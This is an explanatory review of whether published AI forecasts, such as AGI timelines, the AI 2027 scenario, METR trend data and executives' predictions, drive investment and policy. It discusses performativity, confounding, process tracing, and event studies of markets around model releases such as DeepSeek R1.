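# Do AI forecasts drive investment, data-centre construction and policy? The evidence

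## What it means to say that AI forecasts bring about what they predict

AI forecasts are published estimates of what artificial intelligence will be able to do by a given date, or of how much money, hardware and electricity the industry will use. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy institute RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Over the past five years or so, forecasters have moved their dates for AGI from mid-century towards the near term, while technology companies have spent rising sums on data centres. Some critics argue that the forecasts help cause this spending, because a prediction of fast progress attracts the money, staff and political backing that fast progress needs.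 Social scientists use the term performativity for cases where a description or forecast changes the thing it describes.

The claim could hold for some forecasts and fail for others, because the word covers documents with little in common.

### The forecasts and the people who make them

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, publishes the best-known trend data. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Sarma and colleagues report that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and METR's own January 2026 update found a faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR's staff have an interest in attention, in that they want people to see dangerous capabilities coming, but the series is a measurement and becomes a forecast only when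 someone extends the trend into the future.

A timeline scenario is a dated story of how AI may develop. The most prominent is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The team drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model with 200 times the computation of GPT-4. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. At publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a November 2025 note.

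The most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss is by Grace and colleagues. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. Its median for full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents have a stake in their field's standing, but their answers don't raise money for anyone. Crowd forecasts come from sites such as Metaculus, where volunteers enter probabilities and earn a score for accuracy. In July 2026, about 1,900 of them forecast that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Nobody can score that forecast until the event happens, which weakens the incentive to be accurate.

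Executives have the most direct interest in these forecasts because they need investors to believe them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, collected some of their dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In June 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that such dates often follow funding cycles and competitive pressure, but he does not match dates to funding rounds. One of his examples is hard to attribute to the present boom, because Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028 in 2011.

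Research firms sell market-size forecasts, which estimate future AI revenue, to companies and investors. Grid operators such as PJM Interconnection, in the eastern United States, publish yearly forecasts of electricity demand, which now include demand from data centres. Grid operators have reason to fear a power shortage more than a surplus, and utilities that earn a regulated return on what they build have reason to welcome high forecasts.

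These types draw on one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues open *AI 2027* with predictions by three chief executives and base the scenario partly on measured trends. An investor who acts after reading it may therefore be responding to the story, the executives' predictions or the trends.

### The critics' claim and the forecasters' answer

Belsunces Gonçalves makes the causal claim most openly. He calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined technology that people in science and business present with the authority of science. Such fictions work by "orienting behaviour and decision-making, helping not-yet-existent technologies come into being". He uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change so vague and so far in the future that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives, but deep hype has no such date, so he argues that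 it can sustain investment and attention for much longer. He also counts warnings of extinction as deep hype, because they draw attention and lend legitimacy to the people who claim they can prevent it.

His evidence is a set of public statements considered alongside OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025 and Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed. He does not ask what the investors would have done without the statements. He also grants that the visible progress of generative AI makes the idea of AGI more credible, so that progress, rather than the predictions, may have attracted the money.

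Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten thousand). He draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promises easier to keep. He finds that both men disclaim or soften the role of prophet and then adopt it. They present AGI as the next step in human history, admit risks without adjusting their projections for them, and describe a future to which their firms seem indispensable, while hardly mentioning the firms as businesses.

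If readers accept that picture, refusing to build looks pointless. Barkett acknowledges that his method identifies how a text works but cannot establish how its audience receives it, and he calls the essays attempts. He also considers a more mundane explanation, that chief executives write this way to support valuations and manage regulators, and judges it incomplete but not wrong. Under that explanation, executives make the forecast because they need capital.

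A third critic expects forecasts both to help bring about what they predict and to provoke resistance to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI for leaving out this resistance. People who expect to lose their jobs or their autonomy may organise against the technology. He draws a parallel with Marx, whose predictions of class conflict gave ideas to movements that tried to bring the predicted change about, and arguments to their opponents. Jedlička offers the parallel as a heuristic and does not estimate which side would prevail in the case of AI.

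Kokotajlo and colleagues deny that their scenario is a recommendation and write that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They offer prizes for rival scenarios and want concrete predictions on record so that people can check later who was right. But they also hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", which means they want to influence events by warning people. The two aims conflict if the warning succeeds, because a government that heeds it will make the "race" ending less likely.

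Sarma and colleagues concede that AGI forecasts "are not neutral observations of an external reality". They say optimistic forecasts bring funding and talent and suggest urgency to regulators, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their precedent is Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that became a planning target for the industry. They have not measured the effect for AGI, so their claim is about as strong as any plausible argument from a literature review. Language models drafted this review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues also say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because it is hard to see from a probability alone what their choices would change. Both claims can be true if investors respond to forecasts and officials mostly don't.

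Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the more robust signals about AI timelines because it reflects what the industry believes. But if forecasts also drive investment, an analyst who treats the spending as independent confirmation of the forecasts counts the same belief twice.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The critique draws on an idea that the sociologist Robert Merton named in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy starts from "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in a way that makes the false belief come true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter by Michael Biggs, recounts that Merton illustrated the idea with an invented bank run and applied it mainly to racial discrimination. In the bank run, depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money,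 which causes the bank to fail.

Merton could stipulate that the bank in his story was sound, so we know what would have happened without the rumour, but nobody knows when AGI would arrive without forecasts of it. A looser definition is therefore more useful for AI. A forecast is self-fulfilling if its use makes the predicted outcome more likely, whether or not the forecast was false at the start. It is self-defeating if its use makes that outcome less likely.

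The other difference is that withdrawals are enough to ruin a bank, but money is not enough to produce AGI. Investors who believe a forecast of data-centre spending can make it true by spending, but a forecast of machine capability also depends on whether the engineering works, however many chips and researchers they pay for. Belief alone can therefore fulfil predictions about spending and electricity much more easily than predictions about what AI systems will be able to do.

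A forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, as Grunberg and Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on elections, showed in 1954. Some economists had thought that such feedback ruled out accurate forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the problem, traces that objection to Oskar Morgenstern, who held that the influence of economic forecasts on the economy invalidated them. Let x be the published forecast and f(x) the outcome once people have reacted to it, so that the forecast is accurate if f(x) = x. Suppose x and f(x) both lie within the same bounded range. At the bottom of the range f(x) cannot be lower than x, and at the top it cannot be higher, so if f is continuous, there is at least one forecast in the range for which f(x) = x.

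Some invented numbers show what this means for AI. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a date, and that each year by which a forecast undercuts 2040 brings enough extra investment to advance arrival by half a year:

f(x) = 2040 − 0.5 × (2040 − x)

A forecast of 2030 then leads to AGI in 2035, five years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived but five years later than predicted. Suppose instead that early dates alarm governments, and that each year by which a forecast falls before 2040 delays arrival by a fifth of a year. The same forecast then leads to AGI in 2042. In both cases the only accurate forecast is 2040, which has no effect on the arrival date. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performativity, because a forecast that fails can still have had a large influence, while one that comes true may have had none.

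### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

The term "performativity" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that saying "I bet you sixpence" is making a bet. Sociologists of economics use the word more broadly. In *Is Economics Performative?*, MacKenzie (2006) explains that calling economics performative means arguing that it does things in the world as well as describing it. His main case is the model that Black, Scholes and Robert C. Merton developed for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Traders adopted the model in the 1970s, and for a time market prices moved closer to the prices it gave.

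*But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* (Ortmann, 2026) sets out MacKenzie's four grades of performativity. The AI examples below are illustrations, apart from the first.

- **Generic performativity:** participants or regulators use some piece of economics. RAND's analysts use METR's time horizon as an indicator in advice to government, which is use of this kind.
- **Effective performativity:** the use has an effect on economic processes. A company orders more chips than it would have ordered without a particular forecast.
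- **Barnesian performativity**, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: use makes the process more like its depiction. The extra chips bring AGI closer to the forecast date.
- **Counterperformativity:** use makes the process less like its depiction. Legislators read *AI 2027*, restrict the training of large models, and AGI arrives later than it otherwise would.

Ortmann objects that the line between the first two grades is blurred. Traders are part of the market, so when they switch to a new model the market has already changed a little, and all use would count as effective. For forecasts, we can avoid this problem by counting use as effective if it changed the decision, rather than the process in general. This also fits MacKenzie's description of effective use as use that "makes a difference", so that processes which draw on economics differ from those which do not. Such comparisons need care,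 because companies that study AGI forecasts probably differ in other ways from companies that ignore them, and might have bought more chips anyway.

*The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by MacKenzie, makes the requirements more explicit. It argues that a declaration is not enough. A representation must have tangible effects, and whether it does depends on its credibility, the standing of its proponents and how receptive its audience is. Options traders carried sheets of theoretical prices on to the exchange floor and could read a bid directly off them. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 gives a finance director nothing so definite to act on. A power-demand forecast is much more like the traders' sheets, because planners can convert it into megawatts of new plant.

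### The ladder of evidence

The grades suggest an order in which to look for proof. The table lists two weaker kinds of evidence below the grades, because most public discussion of AI forecasts is about who has read or mentioned which forecast.

| Rung | What happens | What would show it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Circulation | People read the forecast and pass it on | Readership figures, press coverage | Any reaction from people who make decisions |
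| 2. Citation | Someone names it in a speech, filing or report | The text itself | Any part in the reasoning |
| 3. Use | Decision-makers work with it | Internal memos, planning models, testimony | A decision that differs from what they would have decided anyway |
| 4. Changed decision | The decision differs because of the forecast | An experiment, a credible comparison, or a rule that converts the forecast into a number | An effect on the predicted outcome |
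| 5. Truer forecast | The outcome moves towards the prediction | An estimate of the outcome with and without the forecast | |

In MacKenzie's terms, a forecast is generically performative when people use it, effectively performative when it changes a decision, and Barnesian when its use makes it more accurate. It is counterperformative when it changes decisions but the outcome moves away from what it predicted.

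Public documents mislead most easily when readers take a citation as proof that a forecast was used. A politician who mentions *AI 2027* has heard of it, but may already have held the same view of AI. A company can cite a market forecast to justify a data centre that its board has already approved, which is symbolic use. A lack of citations doesn't rule out influence either, because firms keep their planning papers confidential and a forecast may shape a budget without appearing in any published text.

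Forecasts are probably often used without changing a decision. For example, a planning team may put three growth forecasts into a spreadsheet and find that the project is profitable under all of them. The team has used the forecasts, but removing any one of them would not have changed its decision. Establishing the fourth rung requires knowing, or estimating well, what the same people would have decided if the forecast had not been published.

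A forecast can change a decision without becoming more likely to come true. Suppose a forecast of AGI persuades one company to order more chips while chip factories are running at full capacity. The company gets its chips sooner and a competitor waits longer. The purchase is worth perhaps billions of dollars, but the industry has no more computing power than it would have had otherwise, and AGI may be no nearer.

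## Why the influence of a forecast is hard to separate from news about AI itself

Suppose an AI laboratory releases a model that does much better than people expected. Forecasters bring their AGI dates forward, and in the same months technology companies raise their budgets for data centres. The model could have caused both changes, so their timing alone does not show that the forecasts caused the spending.

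Forecasts and spending can also move together because the spending comes first. A forecaster who hears that a company plans a much larger data centre has reason to expect capable models sooner. Laboratory staff know their own results before the public does, and can order chips before any forecast reflects those results. Executives who have already decided to build can look for a forecast that justifies the decision. Forecasts may still influence spending, so a plausible alternative explanation doesn't refute the critics.

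### A correlation without any influence

A small model shows how far a common cause can mislead. Let C be true progress in AI. Forecasters see it imperfectly, so their forecast is F = C + u, where a higher F means faster predicted progress and u stands for everything else that moves a forecast, such as the forecaster's method or temperament. Companies also see progress imperfectly and have other reasons to spend, so investment is I = C + v. Suppose that C, u and v are independent and each has a variance of 1. F does not appear in the equation for I, so in this model forecasts have no influence on investment at all. Even so:

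Var(F) = Var(I) = 2

Cov(F, I) = Var(C) = 1

Correlation of F and I = 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

In this model, publishing a wildly optimistic forecast would not change investment at all, even though forecasts and investment have a correlation of 0.5, which is large by the standards of social science.

The obvious remedy is to control for progress, that is, to ask whether forecasts and investment still go together when progress is the same. But nobody observes C directly. We have benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and a benchmark measures progress with some error: X = C + w, where w is independent of the other terms and also has a variance of 1. Each pair among F, I and X then has a correlation of 0.5, and the partial correlation of F and I, controlling for X, is

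(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

Two thirds of the spurious correlation survives, because the benchmark misses part of the progress that moves both forecasts and investment.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give an almost identical example with ice cream. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. The correlation was still 0.33 when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, and fell to about zero only when they controlled for the recorded temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, the link between ice cream and drowning remained statistically significant after they controlled for the subjective ratings.

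More data makes this error worse, because a larger sample lets the researcher detect the spurious leftover correlation with more confidence. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 30,000 observations and fairly noisy measures, a standard test gave a false positive 76% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Averaging more benchmarks would help if their errors were independent. In the model above, the average of k benchmarks leaves a partial correlation of 1/(k + 2), which is 0.17 for four benchmarks and 0.08 for ten. But real AI benchmarks probably share many of their errors, and averaging does not remove shared errors. Sarma and colleagues describe test questions that leak into training data, developers who optimise for the tests, and popular tests on which the leading models already score near the top, so further progress barely changes their scores.

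Even a perfect measure of AI progress would not isolate the influence of forecasts if something else affected both forecasters and investors. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. A wave of enthusiasm in San Francisco, for example, could raise both forecasts and investment even if nobody read anyone else's forecast. If u and v have a covariance of 0.3, the correlation between F and I rises to 0.65, and controlling perfectly for C still leaves a correlation of 0.3.

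Analysts can also control for too much. Suppose a forecast attracts researchers to the field, their work speeds up progress, and the progress attracts investment. The forecast has then caused the investment by way of progress, and an analyst who controls for progress removes the effect they are trying to measure. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that a common cause and an intermediate step like this one can produce exactly the same correlations. Analysts can tell them apart only with outside knowledge about what caused what.

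### Forecasts computed from the same facts

The problem is worst when the forecast is a fixed function of the evidence. Someone who mechanically extends METR's trend line publishes a number that anybody with the same test results could have computed. Let X be the test results and let the forecast be F = 2X. Suppose investment responds to both, so that I = aX + bF. Then I = (a + 2b)X. If the data show that I = 3X, it could be that a = 3 and b = 0, and the forecast had no effect, or that a = 1 and b = 1, and the forecast accounts for two thirds of the response. Collecting more of the same data would not show which is correct, because both fit it equally well.

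*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If a prediction depends only on facts that also affect the outcome directly, researchers cannot recover the prediction's own effect from observation without further assumptions. They can recover it if the prediction contains some randomness, is a more complicated function of the facts than the direct effect is, or comes in steps. For example, if a lender sorts applicants into "risky" and "safe" although their finances differ only gradually, two applicants just either side of the line are nearly alike apart from the prediction.

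All of these routes require a record of what was predicted for each case. *Performative Prediction* describes such an evaluation in Wisconsin, where schools across the state used an early-warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out. If the warnings worked by keeping pupils in school, the predictions should have become less accurate. Wisconsin has many pupils, each with a prediction and an outcome, but AGI forecasts concern one industry. Its few large spenders all watch the same model releases, so there are few independent observations.

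### When the spending comes first

Some forecasts take investment as an input. Compute-centric models project AI progress from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used for training. If companies announce bigger budgets, the projected computation rises and the forecast date moves closer. The forecaster may be right to update, but it means spending has caused the forecast.

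Comparing dates is of limited help in showing whether a forecast influenced investment, because companies plan spending before they report it. A forecaster may learn of a planned data centre and take it into account before the company pays the builders and reports the capital expenditure. The forecast then appears to precede the investment, even though it was based partly on the company's plan. A researcher would need to know when the company made its decision, and companies seldom publish that.

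Forecasters could reduce the problem by publishing conditional forecasts, for example one AGI date if the industry spends $500 billion a year and another if it spends $1 trillion. News about spending would then not change either date, so any revision would reflect new beliefs about the technology. Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasting timelines under different investment scenarios, but because they think decision-makers would find such forecasts more useful.

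*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a simplified Covid example to show the benefit of conditional forecasts. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many, so no single forecast can be correct. (The proof that an accurate forecast exists assumes that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast, but this government reacts at a threshold.) A pair of forecasts, "many infections without distancing, few with it", is correct whatever the government does.

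### Acting before publication

Information usually reaches some people before it reaches the public. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, measured this in share prices. They used language models to label 4.57 million news articles about roughly 3,000 American shares, grouped the articles into events, and subtracted the part of each share's return predicted by its usual relation to the S&P 500. From five days before publication to the close of publication day, prices moved 0.58% in the direction of the news, for good and bad news together. Twenty days later the total movement was only 0.20%. The pattern was even clearer for rumours, with prices moving 0.36% on the day of the rumour and 0.01% on the day of the next ordinary report of the same type about the same company.

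Part of the early price movement is an artefact, because journalists also write about price changes that have already happened. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues counted only first reports, the movement before and at the publication of company earnings fell from 1.41% to 1.02%. They describe the timing of price movements and do not claim that news causes them. Two of them work for the company that sells the news data, but older research also found that markets anticipate news.

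A researcher who examines only the day an AI forecast is published may miss a real effect, because some people may have learned of its content and acted on it earlier. The people who commented on *AI 2027* while the team was writing it, for example, probably knew some of its content before publication. But if the researcher also examines the preceding weeks, the forecast's effect is harder to separate from the effects of other events in those weeks.

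Forecasts by executives raise a further difficulty because executives have inside information. An investor who hears a laboratory's chief executive predict AGI within a few years may reasonably infer that the laboratory has impressive unreleased results. If the investor then puts in money, the forecast has influenced the decision, but as a hint about capabilities, and the same forecast from someone without inside information would have had no effect.

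### Weighing documents

Large data-centre projects are few, but each leaves documents that researchers can examine. Political scientists who study single decisions use process tracing, which means examining evidence from within a case to decide between explanations of it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls it a fundamental tool that scholars often invoke but do not always understand or apply rigorously. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, explains its logic using Bayes' theorem. The researcher starts with a prior probability that an explanation is true, then asks how likely a piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

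The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any data. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that an AGI forecast influenced a company's decision to build. We then find that the company cited the forecast in public. Companies that a forecast influenced might do this in 80% of cases, but companies that it did not influence might do it in 60%, because a citation is cheap and looks good to investors. The probability of influence becomes

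(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

Now suppose that instead we find an internal record, such as a board paper that raises the planned order and gives the forecast as the reason. Such papers rarely reach outsiders, so we might find one in only 20% of influenced cases. But we would find one in perhaps 2% of uninfluenced cases:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.074 ≈ 81%

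The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.33 for the citation and 10 for the internal record. If we search for an internal record and find none, the probability of influence falls only from 30% to 26%.

Process tracers call the internal record a "smoking gun" and the public citation a "straw in the wind". An explanation must also pass "hoop tests" to stay plausible, though passing them adds little support. For forecasts, the natural hoop test is whether the decision came after the forecast was available. If the board approved the data centre before then, the forecast cannot explain the approval.

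Eight independent citations, each with a ratio of 1.33, would together count for as much as the internal record. But Bennett stresses that a piece of evidence adds nothing if another piece wholly determines it. Eight speeches written from the same talking points are therefore closer to one citation than to eight.

The main weakness is that the probabilities are usually guesses, as Bennett acknowledges. If uninfluenced companies produced such board papers in 10% of cases instead of 2%, the probability of influence would be 46% instead of 81%. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much such guesses can change a conclusion. In their invented case, nine observations favour one explanation and three favour its rival. A researcher who considers the evidence strong finds it 156,250 times as likely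 under the first explanation as under the rival, while a more cautious colleague finds it about 15 times as likely.

López and colleagues propose that researchers first count the evidence on each side and then calculate a range. One end uses the assumption most favourable to the rival explanation, and the other treats both explanations alike. For nine observations against three, their formulas give ratios of about 2.7 and 21. A range is less misleading than a single enormous number, but simple counting works badly for AI forecasts. Public citations are plentiful and board papers are scarce, so a count would mostly measure how much companies talk. The method does allow a researcher to give a smoking gun extra weight and check how the result changes.

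A board paper that cites a forecast can also mislead about whether the forecast had any influence. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) makes the general point that one can always imagine another cause behind even the strongest smoking gun. A manager who wants a bigger data centre for other reasons may put an AGI forecast in the board paper to persuade the directors. The forecast would still have influenced the decision if it persuaded them, but not if they would have approved the project anyway.

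The calculation also treats influence as either present or absent. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) recommends the work of the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations can be true at the same time. A company might decide to build because of a new AI model, and to build twice as much because of a forecast. In that case, evidence that the model mattered would not count against the forecast's influence.

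### What different designs could isolate

Forecasts are easier to separate from capability news in some situations than in others. The table compares four situations and shows the highest rung on the ladder of evidence that each could support.

| Design | Why capability news is a less likely explanation | What could still mislead | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scenario that contains no new data | The facts in it were already public | Other news on the same day | Changed decision |
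| A forecast that enters a formula | The rule gives the result for any other forecast | The forecast may itself reflect real orders | Changed decision, and sometimes a truer forecast |
| Random assignment | Chance decides who sees which forecast | Answers in a study may differ from real spending | Changed decision, for the participants |
| A forecast that moves against capability news | A common cause would move both the same way | Forecasters may have read the same news differently | Changed decision, weakly |

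Investors react within hours, so a scenario without new data, such as the one published by the research firm Citrini, can help separate a forecast's effect from that of AI news, whereas event studies of model releases mostly measure the response to news about capabilities. The scenario must also appear on a day without other major market news. *AI 2027* appeared the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so share prices on 3 April 2025 are almost no evidence of its effect. Even without such news, a scenario may move prices by drawing attention to facts that investors had neglected, in which case the publication had an effect but its prediction may not have.

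When a forecast enters a formula, as in some power auctions, estimating its effect is mostly arithmetic. A researcher can put a lower demand forecast into the formula and recalculate the price, although bidders might also have behaved differently had the forecast been lower. Some rules apply only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Researchers can then compare cases just above and just below it, which are nearly alike for the reason Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give, but the comparison is reliable only near the threshold.

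Random assignment is the only one of the four designs that rules out all three of common causes, reverse causation and anticipation. But nobody can randomly assign AGI forecasts to the boards of the largest technology companies, so researchers have to study smaller decisions or ask people what they would do. The results also apply only to forecasts like those in the experiment. If participants saw dates of 2030 and 2040, we learn little about how they would respond to 2100.

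The influence of forecasts is hard to isolate partly because they rarely move against news about AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues mention that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, while AI systems were still improving. The later date should have dampened spending if investors were following his forecasts, but not if they were following the technology. This test is weak because he may have moved his date after judging that the improvements were slower than expected, and investors could have made the same judgement without him.

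### Forecasts that nobody noticed

Researchers using these designs usually study well-known forecasts. Suppose 100 AI scenarios appear in a year, and each has a 5% chance of coinciding with an unrelated sharp fall in share prices. About five will do so. If newspapers write about those five, a researcher who finds scenarios through press coverage will conclude that scenarios reliably precede falls, although none of them caused one. How well known a forecast becomes also depends on news about AI capabilities, because readers pay more attention to a prediction of rapid progress when a striking new model has just made it believable.

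Executives also choose which forecasts to cite. Forecast dates differ by decades, so a company that has already settled its plans can find one to match. If companies did this, the forecasts they cite would correlate almost perfectly with their spending without having influenced it.

A sounder method is to start with a list of predictions compiled for another purpose. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. The analysis tested accuracy and found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts. A researcher could ask whether anyone changed a budget because of each prediction on such a list. The share with no detectable effect would be as informative as the share that changed a budget. Even this list leaves out predictions that no one kept a record of.

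Researchers also see only some of the decisions that forecasts may have influenced. A finished data centre leaves records such as planning applications, contracts and accounts. But if a sceptical forecast persuades a company to drop a project before announcing it, outsiders will probably never learn about the decision. Studies of existing data centres will therefore tend to miss the forecasts that held spending back.

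## Bond yields and share prices around AI model releases

The prices of shares and long-term bonds depend on what investors expect over the coming decades, so they should move when investors change their minds about AI. Economists test this with event studies, which compare price changes around a dated event with the changes expected without it. The main AI event studies use model releases, so they measure the response to news about AI capabilities. They are relevant to the claim that AI forecasts drive investment because they show how large the market's response to AI news is and how hard it is to detect.

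### How an event study works

The researcher chooses a dated event and a window around it wide enough to include leaks beforehand and slow reactions afterwards. They then estimate how the asset would have moved without the event. For a share, this estimate is usually the whole market's return during the window multiplied by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this estimate. A single abnormal return could be a coincidence, so the researcher averages over many events and checks whether the average is larger than ordinary days would produce.

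DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market (an invented beta), its expected return was −3.0% and its abnormal return was −14.0%. Because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, subtracting the expected return also removes a little of the reaction to DeepSeek.

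Choosing the event date is harder than doing the arithmetic. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion of market value a week after the release, when DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, therefore uses 27 January. That is reasonable in a study of public attention, but a researcher who picks a date because share prices fell on it is certain to find a fall. Taboga bases his windows on market commentary and admits that their boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. He also notes that companies were reporting earnings at the time, and he presents his figures as unadjusted returns without claiming a cause.

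Still, the pattern of losses suggests that R1's low cost worried investors. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying base model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research. These cost claims were mostly DeepSeek's own, and later analyses questioned them. If they were true, analysts had overestimated future demand for chips. In July 2026 another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best models but had no comparable price advantage. The S&P 500 again lost 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI lost 35.1%. This fits Taboga's view that investors treated R1 as news about the cost of AI and K3 as news about competition. However, these are only two events, and the second coincided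 with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in semiconductor shares.

The pessimism about chips was not self-fulfilling. Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not fall in the eighteen months after R1's release, and that use of both open and closed models grew.

### What theory predicts for interest rates

A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they discount future profits less. A government bond pays a fixed sum with no direct connection to AI, so its price is a better guide to how investors see the economy as a whole. Economists usually quote bond prices as yields, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. When investors bid up the price, the yield falls.

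Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, showed that standard theory makes a clear prediction about real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today. So do people who expect AI to kill them. In either case borrowers must offer more to attract savings, and real rates rise. A simplified version of the relationship is

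r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and δ is the yearly probability of an event after which wealth no longer matters. That event could be extinction or an economy of unlimited abundance. The coefficient γ, called relative risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 2, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points, and each additional point of extinction probability raises it by one. An investor who came to expect growth of 11% a year instead of 2% would demand a rate 18 points higher.

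Rates have not behaved like this. In the forum post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than short timelines implied or markets were badly underestimating it. In both cases, bond investors as a group had not adopted the forecasts of imminent AGI. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

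A low level of rates might have many causes. Changes in rates when AI news arrives are more informative.

### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured those changes in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 31 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The releases fall on 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on the same day. The bonds are ordinary US Treasuries and TIPS, which are Treasuries whose payments rise with inflation.

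They use windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. Wide windows are necessary because some outsiders see models early. METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. But wide windows overlap when releases come close together, and sixteen of the thirty dates are in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by estimating one regression for all trading days:

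Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in a bond's yield on day t, α(j) is the typical change j trading days from a release, and ε(t) is everything else. The sum has one term for every release whose window includes day t. For example, 8 August 2025 was the third trading day after Claude Opus 4.1 and the first after GPT-5, so the equation for that day contains α(3) and α(1). Adding up the estimated α's over the whole window gives the total change in the yield around a typical release.

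The correction is exact only if every release produces the same pattern and the effects of neighbouring releases add together. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that releases may differ but prefer an imperfect correction to none. By their list of dates, every trading day in 2025 falls within 30 trading days of a release, so that year has no days outside the longer window to use for comparison.

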